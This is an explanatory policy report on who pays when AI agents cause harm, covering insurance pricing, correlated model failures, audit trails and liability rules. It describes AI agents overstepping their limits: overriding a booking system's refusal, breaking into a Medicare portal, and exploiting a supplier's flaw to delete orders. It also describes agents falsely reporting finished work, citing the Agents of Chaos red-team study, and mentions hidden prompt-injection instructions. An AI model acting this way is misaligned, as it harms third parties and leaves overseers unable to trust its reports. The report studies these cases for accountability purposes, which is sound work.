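Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. When every customer paid the same price, the average error was $17,700 per task; using the traces cut it to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The safest customers leave a market like that, which raises the average risk and therefore the premium.

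The paper also applies the method to 1,000 real traces from coding agents. Pricing alone didn't prevent any losses. Stopping risky actions for review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. The method reviewed 19% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction by reviewing 51%.

The $569 error shows that the method works in a simulation whose traces were generated to reflect each task's hidden risk. Real traces may be much less informative. On 5,000 coding traces, the method gave a failed task a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dollar losses also come from scenarios and public incidents rather than insurance claims. An expert who checked 300 of the study's labels accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests the labels are reasonable but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are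 accurate.

The method also bases the price of harm mainly on the value of the customer's own assets. That suits a company insuring its database, but a stranger's loss depends on what the stranger owns. The researchers think an insurer can price cover only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent has no comparable history. The wholesaler's invoice agent might qualify, but the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal probably wouldn't.

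### Does insurance make companies more careful?

Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers can limit this by having the customer pay the first part of each claim, charging careless customers more, or refusing to cover anyone who skips basic precautions.

The best-known evidence on compulsory cover comes from car insurance. In 2004 the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which many states made motor insurance compulsory. They looked at how insurance changed after the new laws and how traffic deaths then changed. Simply comparing places with many and few insured drivers could have been misleading, because people may be more likely to insure where the roads are dangerous. Each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers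 led to a rise of about 2% in deaths.

That effect is surprisingly large. If the newly insured 1% of drivers had been causing 1% of deaths, they would have had to cause three times as many to raise the total by 2%. Uninsured drivers may already have been more dangerous than average, and some may have driven more once they had cover. Even so, the size of the estimate deserves some scepticism. Its direction is easier to believe, because motor insurers then knew a driver's past claims but couldn't see how he drove.

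An AI insurer could see much more if it had access to the agent's logs. Trout summarises a long dispute about whether insurers would use such access well. In 2012 the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can act as private regulators, because an insurer that will pay for accidents has to work out which precautions prevent them. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often fail to do this, because they underprice risks to win customers and because safety research helps their competitors as much as themselves. They also argued that some insurers encourage box-ticking or help customers hide information from potential claimants.

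The historical evidence on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and many products later became hard to sell without its mark. Cyber insurers, by contrast, relied for years on annual questionnaires that customers often answered wrongly. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which losses at insured German businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economry rose by 250%. The slower growth is encouraging, but businesses that buy cyber insurance may be better run than those that don't.

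Nuclear power is the strongest case for regulation by insurance. Insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and can change a premium by up to about 40% based on the engineers' reports. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But a powerful government regulator also oversees nuclear plants, so insurance can't be the only reason for their safety.

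Trout concludes that insurers regulate best when they cover a few large companies against catastrophes and don't have to compete for customers. A handful of frontier developers fit that description quite well, but a florist who uses an agent does not, because dozens of insurers might compete for her business and none could afford to inspect the agent. For small deployers, compulsory insurance would mainly pay victims, and the safety benefit would depend on cheap automatic checks, such as confirming that the agent has a spending limit.

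Insurance may also do little to make companies more open. An insurer wants full information from its customer but doesn't want a claimant to have it. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. They don't expect developers to volunteer embarrassing near misses.

### When every copy fails at once

Insurance works by pooling risks that are unlikely to all cause losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 because of an agent. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always be below $13 million, so the insurer can charge each business a little over $1,000 and keep a modest reserve.

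Now suppose all 10,000 agents use the same model, and the losses come from a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing in any year. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Adding more customers makes the bad year worse. To be sure of paying, the insurer has to hold $1 billion in reserve, and the cost of holding it could make the premium too expensive.

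The real market is between these extremes. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models too flattering, and withdrew it a week later. Every business using that version would have received the same fault. Trout and colleagues mention some protections, such as the backup models from other developers that many businesses keep, and say no shared flaw has yet caused a major insured loss.

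For now, insurers protect themselves with low coverage limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach today is to exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. Under that exclusion, if the wholesaler's agent crashed a stranger's website, the insurer might pay when the wholesaler had set the wrong limit for the agent, but not when the model tended to ignore limits. Telling these causes apart could require running the same instructions on the bare model to see whether it makes the same mistake.

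Leung and colleagues compare six longer-term remedies and expect them to develop in roughly the order shown.

| Remedy | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnities from model developers | The developer pays for some of the harm its model causes | Developers won't accept unlimited liability for every use |
| Using several developers' models | One flaw affects fewer agents | The backup has to work when needed |
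| A mutual | Members share ordinary losses and buy outside cover for large ones | Members need similar risks |
| A reinsurance pool | Insurers share the largest losses with one another | Insurers must agree which losses count |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens | Nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger |
| A government backstop | The state pays above a set amount | Companies may take less care |

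Governments sometimes have to provide the backstop in a hurry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. The US terrorism insurance programme brought insurers back, but Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A government that arranged its backstop before a disaster could demand safety measures or fees in return.

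If a legislature made insurance for AI agents compulsory, it would have to stop insurers from excluding failures of the underlying model. Otherwise the policies would not cover the accident that harmed the most people. Insurers that had to cover these failures would need to pass the risk to someone else. A shared layer of cover paid for by the model developers is probably the best option, because only they can fix the model.

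## Audit trails: what a record must show when nobody approved the action

An audit trail records an agent's instructions, its actions and the authority behind them in enough detail for someone to reconstruct events later. An insurer whose policy excludes failures of the underlying model needs this record to show that the model failed, and a victim needs it to show at least whose agent did the damage. When there is no human approver to question, the record may be the only evidence of why the agent acted.

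Courts often can't apply a liability rule without a record, because even strict liability requires someone to connect the harm to a particular company's agent. But a record doesn't by itself make anybody responsible, and even a perfect log won't help a victim if the law excludes her kind of loss.

### What the record has to hold

An investigator needs a record of everything the agent read before it acted, including the user's request, the builder's standing instructions, the agent's stored memories and the text of any email or webpage it opened, since an attacker may have hidden instructions there. Some agents can rewrite their own standing instructions, so the record must include the wording in force when the agent acted.

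The record also needs the exact version of the model. Developers often replace cloud models, and an expert rerunning the incident, as the English taskforce suggested, has to use the same version. The record should show who granted each permission and when. If the agent triggered an alarm, the record should also show who received it and what they did.

The most important entries are usually the tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other systems. The log should keep each command together with its reply. It should also identify the agent that sent the command, because an agent may start copies of itself or pass work to subagents that no longer exist when someone reviews the log.

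The log may contain evidence against the company that keeps it, so the record needs protection against later changes. A common method gives each entry a short code, calculated from the entry itself and the code before it. If someone alters entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. The company could recalculate all the codes to hide a change, so it should also send the latest code to an outsider, such as its insurer, every hour. The outsider can then detect any change to earlier entries. The codes can't show that the entries were accurate or complete in the first place.

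### A cancelled booking

Suppose several businesses share a refrigerated warehouse. One night a wholesaler's agent cancels a florist's booking to make room for the wholesaler's own goods, and $12,000 worth of her flowers spoil. Nobody approved the cancellation. The table lists the main entries from the agent's log.

| Time | Entry | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:04 | The wholesaler's manager gives the agent an administrator's login to the booking system | Deployer |
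| 4 March, 01:00 | The agent's builder switches it to a new version of the model | Developer, if the new version behaves worse |
| 5 March, 16:30 | A clerk asks the agent to find cold storage for the next day's delivery | Nobody |
| 5 March, 23:12 | The booking system replies that the warehouse is full | Nobody |
| 5 March, 23:13 | The agent reads a message from a haulier's account, wrongly claiming that the florist no longer needs her space | Outsider |
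| 5 March, 23:14 | The agent tries to cancel her booking, and the system refuses without her consent | Developer |
| 5 March, 23:15 | The agent uses the administrator's login to override the refusal | Developer and deployer |
| 5 March, 23:16 | The agent reports to the clerk that it found space without affecting any other booking | Developer |

The clerk made a reasonable request. The manager gave the agent a power it didn't need, and without that power the refusal at 23:14 would have saved the flowers. The builder's share of the blame depends partly on the update. Suppose experts recreate the situation 100 times with each version of the model. If the old version overrides the refusal twice and the new one 40 times, the update looks like a serious mistake that testing could have caught. If both override it 40 times, the update made no difference, but the builder still supplied an agent that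 ignores refusals.

The haulier's role is harder to settle. The log shows which account sent the message, but a careless employee, a thief or another company's agent could have written it. Only the haulier's records could show who or what did.

If the wholesaler had kept only the clerk's request and the agent's final report, the record would show a sensible instruction and a successful result.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts examine the harmful step by asking four questions they can answer from a log. Did a person set an overall goal? Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects a third party, without confirmation?

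In the florist's case, the clerk set a goal, and the agent pursued it through a cancellation that harmed a stranger, without asking anyone. Yao would compare the agent to an independent contractor who chose a bad method. The person who only set the goal is generally not liable for the method, so a court would look at whichever company gave the agent such broad powers without requiring confirmation. If the agent had abandoned the clerk's goal for one of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

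Yao applies the same questions to the case of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The log would need to show whether he had a real chance to check that commitment before the agent made it.

The question about permissions is the hardest. The administrator's login allowed the agent to cancel the florist's booking, but nobody at the wholesaler had the right to cancel it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had access, but not what legal authority it acted under. A log should therefore record each permission and its purpose.

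### When the agent's own report is wrong

The false report at 23:16 has real precedents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on isolated servers with email, shared chat channels and long-term memory. The agents could run almost any command and edit their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

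The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, and five further attempts that failed. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, or damaged the systems they ran on. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the server showed that it hadn't. One reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An agent can make a false report without being deceptive, since it may just assume that a command worked.

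In another case, an agent disabled its owner's email at a stranger's request. The study lists five parties that might be to blame: the stranger, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developers of the agent software, and the company that trained the model. It concludes that under current designs, responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced.

That conclusion is probably too strong about attribution, at least in the laboratory. The researchers had the chat logs and controlled the servers, so they knew who had asked for what and what the agent had done. They couldn't tell which of the five should pay, because that is a legal choice and can't be read from a log. Victims outside the laboratory rarely have such good evidence.

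The study can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and people started most of the agents' actions. Newer models may do better. But even a few false reports show that an investigator shouldn't rely on an agent's description of its own work. In the florist's case, the warehouse's records would immediately show that the report was false.

### Six months of logs

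The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The table summarises Article 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), Article 19 (activeMind.legal) and Article 26 (European Commission).

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (developer) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
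| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls | At least six months |

All three articles apply from the postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amended law (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) exempts systems already on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

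Article 12 is vague about what a log must contain. It requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help monitor the system in use. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act doesn't expressly require any high-risk system to record tool calls or the person who granted a permission.

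Six months is also short. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could expect a longer one, but a company will be tempted to treat the minimum as enough. If a victim discovers the harm after seven months, the company may have lawfully deleted the evidence. The 39 months that Britain is considering for self-driving cars would prevent most such cases.

The AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly, can order a company to retain data. But it may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a victim seeking compensation can't count on getting that data. The wholesaler's booking agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case none of these duties would apply.

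### What cars record

Rules for vehicle recorders are much more specific. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the American road safety regulator, extends the recording from the last five seconds before a crash to the last 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten. An investigator will have about 200 readings of a car's speed instead of about ten. After petitions to reconsider the rule, the regulator decided to phase it in over four years from September 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026).

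Automated cars also need a recorder that shows who was driving. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, reports a UN working group's definition, under which the device should help establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* adds that the recorder can show whether the system followed the right procedure in an emergency. EU rules on crash recorders (EUR-Lex) require manufacturers to protect the data against manipulation and make it available through a standard interface.

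A standard interface for agents' logs would also help, because investigators could then compare logs from different companies. An agent's log has to run continuously, and the company has to keep it long enough for someone to notice the harm. A car's crash recorder needs to keep only a few seconds of data because the crash marks which seconds matter. An agent that enters someone else's system produces no such signal, and OpenAI took almost two months to identify the Medicare breach.

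### Chains of agents

The record becomes harder to assemble when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes one company's agent passing work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. An agent chooses its suppliers during the task, whereas a carmaker chooses its brakes before it sells the car. No person picked the combination of agents, and the deployer may not know that the other two companies took part.

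Each company might hold only its own part of the record. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of still having its logs, the chance that all five do is only about 59%.

Shapira and colleagues found problems that don't arise when one agent works alone. One agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for messages from another copy of itself. In another case, two agents rightly concluded that an email was fraudulent, but both had relied on a chat identity that the sender claimed to have compromised, so their agreement was not a real second check. The name on a message is therefore poor evidence of who sent it.

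Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that others could verify.

An agent identifier would work like a number plate, which agents now lack. The responsible company would give the agent a cryptographic key to sign its messages and actions, and the recipient would check the signature against a register. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative whose priorities include agent identity and authorisation. OpenTelemetry, a software project, has published common formats for recording what agents do. The registration scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* would also link an agent's identity to a legally responsible owner.

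Identifiers would mainly help with agents whose owners cooperate, because an agent can still break into a website that refuses unidentified visitors. A stolen key would be worse than a missing one, because the log would point to the wrong company. This is a realistic worry, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had exposed.

Even a complete log doesn't determine how several companies should share the damages. Srinivasan suggests several possible rules. The most promising for improving records seems to be a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. A developer that may have to pay for its suppliers' mistakes has a strong reason to choose suppliers that keep logs and will share them.

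### Should a missing log count against the company?

The company most likely to face a claim often controls the main evidence. Yao argues that courts should treat missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective design. A court could also infer that the missing entries were unfavourable to the company that controlled the logging, or require that company to disprove the claim.

This would go well beyond current American practice. In federal courts, a judge can generally tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve records normally begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. A company that never logged its agent's actions hasn't lost any records, so the rule doesn't apply. Where no law requires logs, the European directive's presumption against companies that withhold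 evidence largely fails to cover such a company either. English courts have been more willing to help claimants, as in the case of the shipping company that failed to measure noise levels.

Privacy is the most serious objection to Yao's proposal. A full log may include customers' emails, medical details and passwords, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. European data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats six months as the legal minimum for keeping logs, but a company that keeps everything for years would need a better justification than the chance of a lawsuit.

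One compromise would be to keep the times, commands and permissions for several years and delete most of the messages sooner. But a deleted message may be the one in which a thief hid his instructions. For acts that affect outsiders, it would be safer to keep the messages encrypted and leave the key with an independent custodian, who would release it only under a court order.

Logs can reveal trade secrets, such as a builder's standing instructions or the model's written reasoning. Judges already protect secret formulas and source code by limiting who may see them, and a company can reasonably ask for the same protection for its logs. It has a much weaker case for not recording the information at all.

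For most deployers, the cost of storage is a poor excuse for not keeping logs. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each needs 50 kilobytes of text, six months of logs take up about 18 gigabytes, which cost less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Securing the logs and paying someone to examine them cost more. A developer that runs billions of tests faces a much larger bill, but it also has far more money and expertise.

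It would be unfair to penalise a florist for missing logs that only her agent's builder could have kept. Yao's version largely avoids this because the inference applies to whoever controlled the logging. Courts should also allow for logs lost innocently, such as in a fire, if the company had taken sensible precautions. Where neither side could have kept the evidence, Yao accepts that strict liability would serve victims better.

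### What makes a company keep good records

Suppose ten people a year each bring a $1 million claim over harm caused by the same agent, and the developer is responsible in six cases and somebody else in four. With complete logs, all six cases can be proved, and the developer pays $6 million. Without logs, perhaps two of the ten people can prove their case, and the developer pays $2 million. Keeping logs therefore costs the developer an extra $4 million a year in damages, far more than it spends on storage.

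If courts instead presume that the developer was responsible whenever its log is missing, a developer that keeps no logs loses all ten cases and pays $10 million. Keeping logs now saves it $4 million. The developer also no longer benefits from keeping only the favorable records, because it loses every case in which the log is missing.

A presumption works only if victims sue. If each of them had lost $500, few would sue, and the developer might still prefer to keep no logs. Legislatures would then need to require developers to keep logs, with fines for gaps, whether or not anyone has made a claim. They would also have to specify what the logs must contain, including the workload of anyone who approved an action.

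Records prevent harm only if someone examines them in time, and OpenAI didn't do that in the Medicare case. An insurer that sets premiums using an agent's logs would have a reason to examine them sooner, though it has no duty to warn strangers about what it finds.

Courts could also treat a company as if it knew whatever a reasonable review of its own logs would have revealed. This would remove the advantage that negligence law can give to companies that don't look for faults. By itself, the rule would encourage companies to keep fewer logs, so it needs to be combined with a duty to keep them.

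## One harm under each rule

Good records help a court find out what an agent did, but the liability rule determines who pays for the harm and which company has a reason to prevent the next accident. An invented case makes the rules easier to compare.

A small firm uses an AI agent to buy surgical gloves. The agent finds that other customers have reserved all the stock at a hospital supplier. Without anyone's approval, it exploits a flaw in the supplier's ordering system and deletes every order. The supplier loses $8 million. One hospital never receives its delivery, and a patient there suffers an injury worth $2 million in damages. Neither the supplier nor the patient has a contract with the firm or the agent's developer.

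Suppose the chance of this accident is 10% a year. The developer could spend $150,000 a year on a monitor that stops the agent when it tries to get around an obstacle, which would cut the chance to 4%. The firm, as the deployer, could spend $50,000 a year on tighter permissions, which would halve whatever chance remains. The firm has $500,000 in assets.

| Precautions | Yearly chance | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
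|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Monitor only | 4% | $150,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 |
| Permissions only | 5% | $50,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Both | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The total cost is lowest if both companies act. Even then the agent costs $400,000 a year, so it's worth running only if its benefits exceed that.

### Who would act

If only the deployer is liable, neither company acts. The deployer can't lose more than $500,000, so tighter permissions would cost it $50,000 but cut its expected payment only from $50,000 to $25,000. It would also run the agent for any benefit above $50,000, although the agent does $1 million of expected harm.

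The deployer wouldn't pay the developer to install the monitor either, because the monitor would save it only $30,000. Five similar customers could just cover the cost if they paid the developer everything they saved. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of bargaining and finds that a model provider may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the gain. The paper's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

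A developer that is strictly liable for the whole loss does add the monitor, because it saves the developer $600,000. The CLAIM Act would produce this result if it covered financial losses, and so would the SAFE AI Act's clause on unintended actions. But the deployer owes nothing, so it leaves its permissions as they are. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that any party not exposed to the loss will tend to underinvest in preventing it.

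A contract could solve this. With the monitor in place, the developer still expects to pay $400,000 a year, and tighter permissions would halve that. The developer could offer the deployer a $60,000 discount for tightening them, and both would gain. It would need to check the settings, which is much easier for a cloud service than for a model the customer has downloaded.

The European product liability directive would make the developer pay for the patient's injury but not the supplier's loss, because only natural persons can claim. Under this rule, the monitor would save the developer $120,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer wouldn't install it.

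Compulsory insurance can make the deployer tighten the agent's permissions. If the deployer is strictly liable and has to insure for the full $10 million, a fair premium is $1 million with loose permissions and $500,000 with tight ones. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, tighter permissions save the deployer nothing. Few small firms could afford even $500,000, so most would stop using the agent, which is the right result unless the agent is unusually valuable.

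A scheme like Britain's for self-driving cars would cover the patient but not the supplier's financial loss. Tighter permissions would then cut a risk-based premium from $200,000 to $100,000, which would be enough to get the deployer to tighten them. If the developer had already installed the monitor, tighter permissions would cut the premium only from $80,000 to $40,000, which wouldn't be enough.

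### If the victims must prove carelessness

Both precautions easily pass the Hand formula, so a company that omits one is negligent. If neither company acts and courts always notice the missing monitor, the developer expects to pay $1 million a year, so it would rather spend $150,000 on the monitor and owe nothing. But if victims can prove the omission in only one case out of ten, the developer expects to pay $100,000 a year and skips the monitor. Presuming fault when logs are missing would raise the victims' chances. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy would help them less, since they would still have to identify the omission.

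These figures assume that the supplier can recover its $8 million. If a court treats the loss as purely financial and rejects the claim, the developer's exposure falls to $200,000. The monitor would then be worthwhile only if victims' claims succeeded more than 75% of the time.

Negligence law has less effect on the deployer. A careless deployer expects to lose at most $50,000 a year, exactly what tighter permissions cost. Once the developer has installed the monitor, that maximum falls to $20,000, and the deployer would need more than $1.25 million in assets for tighter permissions to save it money.

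The victims would also have trouble proving causation. Tighter permissions prevent exactly half of these accidents, so statistics alone can't show that tighter permissions would *probably* have prevented this one. The agent's log might prove it, if it shows that the agent broke in with a tool that tighter permissions would have removed.

Herbosch would combine strict liability for developers with a duty of care for deployers that grows as they learn more about the agent. In this case, the developer would install the monitor, but the deployer would still have too little at stake to act unless it had to carry insurance.

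### Dividing the damages

Suppose a jury finds both companies careless and puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the deployer. Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own percentage of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full damages from either company.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
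| Several-only liability | $6 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Joint and several liability | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | Nothing |

The usual reason for joint and several liability is that some harm is indivisible. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) gives the example of two careless hunters who shoot the same person. If either shot alone would have killed the victim, both hunters are liable for the death. If one hits an arm and the other a leg, each is liable only for the wound he caused. The wiped orders are more like the death, because nobody can separate the orders lost through the developer's carelessness from those lost through the deployer's.

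A company that pays more than its share can seek contribution, which means recovering the excess from the others who are liable. Under the UK's *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, a court sets a "just and equitable" share, which can be anywhere from nothing to full reimbursement. In an English case published by The National Archives, a worker fell through a hole on a building site. One firm settled with him and claimed a contribution from another firm's insurers. The judge put 20% of the fault on the worker and divided the rest equally between the two firms.

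The *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, reproduced by Open Casebook, divides contributions equally regardless of fault, and some American states have done the same. Under that rule, the developer could claim $5 million from the deployer instead of $4 million, but it would still collect only $500,000.

Most American states have modified joint and several liability, according to the law firm Kennedys. Florida has largely abolished it, which is why Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation in the Benavides case. The Florida Statutes' *Comparative fault* provision covers both strict liability and product liability claims. A defendant can reduce its share by proving that someone the victim didn't sue was at fault. A Florida developer would therefore have good reason to blame a deployer with no money.

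The California Supreme Court has explained that the state's voters chose a compromise in 1986. Under the California Civil Code's *Several Liability for Non-economic Damages*, defendants are liable only for their own share of damages for harms such as pain and distress, but they can still be jointly liable for financial losses. If $800,000 of the patient's damages were for pain, she could collect $480,000 of that from the developer, plus all $1.2 million for treatment and lost earnings.

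The European directive protects the patient better. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), liability is joint and several, and the deployer's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the developer owes her.

Colorado has chosen several-only liability for some AI cases. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a new law divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. The law concerns discrimination, so it wouldn't apply to the wiped orders. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes a clause that voids contracts between the two that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own violations.

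The choice between these rules can also affect whether the developer uses the monitor. If the developer is strictly liable but expects to bear less than 25% of the damages, the monitor saves it less than $150,000, so it doesn't use it. Under joint and several liability, the developer uses the monitor whatever its share, because it will end up paying almost all the damages. The deployer's decision doesn't change, since it can't lose more than it has.

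Joint and several liability isn't always better when companies might go bankrupt. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, model two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. If one firm has no money, the other may be able to pay for its own share of the damage but not for the whole. Making the second firm liable for everything can lead it to behave as if it, too, had nothing to lose, which they call a domino effect. A small agent builder might react the same way, though a large model developer probably wouldn't.

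Dividing fault is also harder in practice than these percentages suggest. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives an example in which one company supplies data, another trains a model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. The paper suggests borrowing from American law on contaminated land, so that each company would have to disprove its share of the fault.

### Blaming the supplier or the machine

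The supplier might share the blame if it kept no backups. If it were 25% responsible, comparative fault would cut its damages to $6 million but leave the patient's unchanged. In Florida, a supplier more than 50% at fault would get nothing. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which being even 1% at fault can defeat the whole claim.

Jurors may also want to blame the agent. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in short invented cases involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

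Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the answers the researchers analysed. In 71 of these, at least part of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of to the company that supplied the AI. Some of this was rescaling, since everyone else's percentage has to rise when one party drops out. After allowing for that, blame still shifted to users or victims in 26 of the 95 answers where the researchers could make the calculation.

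Suppose the jury first puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 20% on the agent. Under several-only liability, the victims collect $7.5 million if the jury then moves the agent's share to the developer, but only $5.5 million if it moves that share to the deployer. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Joint and several liability wouldn't help when jurors shift the blame to the victims.

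Under the proposal, jurors might invent a little fault to make a rich company pay, though the study found only a small effect of this kind. After learning about a rule with a fault threshold, participants crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, so they might behave differently.

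### What the numbers depend on

The number of customers probably matters most. The example charges the whole cost of the monitor to one deployment, but a model developer can usually protect all its customers with the same monitor. With two customers like this one, a developer liable only for injuries to patients would install the monitor because doing so would save it $240,000. An agent builder that writes software for a single client can't spread the cost this way.

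The 10% chance is deliberately high. If every probability were a tenth as large, the monitor would prevent only $60,000 of expected harm for this customer and wouldn't be worth its cost. Tighter permissions would at best break even, and only without the monitor.

The result also depends on the deployer's assets and which losses count. A strictly liable deployer saves money by tightening permissions only if it has more than $1 million in assets, or more than $2.5 million if the monitor is already in place. A strictly liable developer installs the monitor for this one customer if an accident would cost the developer more than $2.5 million. Letting the supplier recover slightly more than $500,000 of its $8 million loss would therefore be enough to make the developer install it.

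The strict liability figures depend on victims always tracing the agent, suing and recovering their exact loss. If one accident in five led to a successful claim, the monitor would save the developer only $120,000, even under strict liability. A developer might still install the monitor to protect its reputation, which the example leaves out.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the gloves case as if the rule were in force and covered AI agents. It leaves out the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because nobody intended the break-in, and the RISE Act, because buying gloves isn't a professional service.

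| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Effect on care | Effect on deployment | Effect on disclosure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any careless company | Duty, carelessness and causation | Both act if courts notice omissions and the deployer can pay | Little | Can reward thin records | Often excludes financial loss |
| Strict liability for the deployer alone | Deployer, up to its assets | Causation | Neither acts | Deters only firms with enough to lose | Developer has little reason to share test results | Deployer can't pay |
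| European product liability directive | Developer, for the patient only | Defect and causation, with some presumptions | Developer doesn't act for one customer | Small reduction | Courts can order disclosure | Supplier gets nothing |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer, or a deployer that knew the risk | Poor safeguards against foreseeable hacking | Developer acts if courts notice the omission | Little | Can discourage candid records | Covers only hacking |
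| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or the deployer if the developer can't pay | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Developer may act, but the deployer has little reason to | Steers buyers towards solvent developers | Can reward thin records | Unclear whether the supplier can sue |
| Strict liability for the developer | Developer | Causation | Developer acts, and the deployer does if a contract requires it | Higher prices reduce it | Internal records matter less, but tracing still matters | Deployer can be careless |
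| British vehicle scheme, adapted | Insurer first, then perhaps the developer | The agent caused the injury | Risk-based premiums can make the deployer act | Premiums and authorisation limit it | Heavy penalties for hiding safety information | Supplier gets nothing |
| Strict deployer liability with full insurance | Deployer's insurer | Causation | Deployer acts if the premium reflects risk | Premiums deter low-value uses | Insurer may see logs that victims can't | Flat premiums remove the incentive |
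| Nuclear-style scheme for catastrophes | Nobody, because the accident is too small | Not applicable | None here | Premiums may deter the riskiest models | Developers have a reason to check one another | Ignores ordinary accidents |
| Permits, as for driverless taxis | Nobody, without a separate claim | Nothing, because the regulator acts | Developer acts if it expects a suspension to cost over $2.5 million | Regulator can stop it | Strong reason to be honest with the regulator | No compensation |
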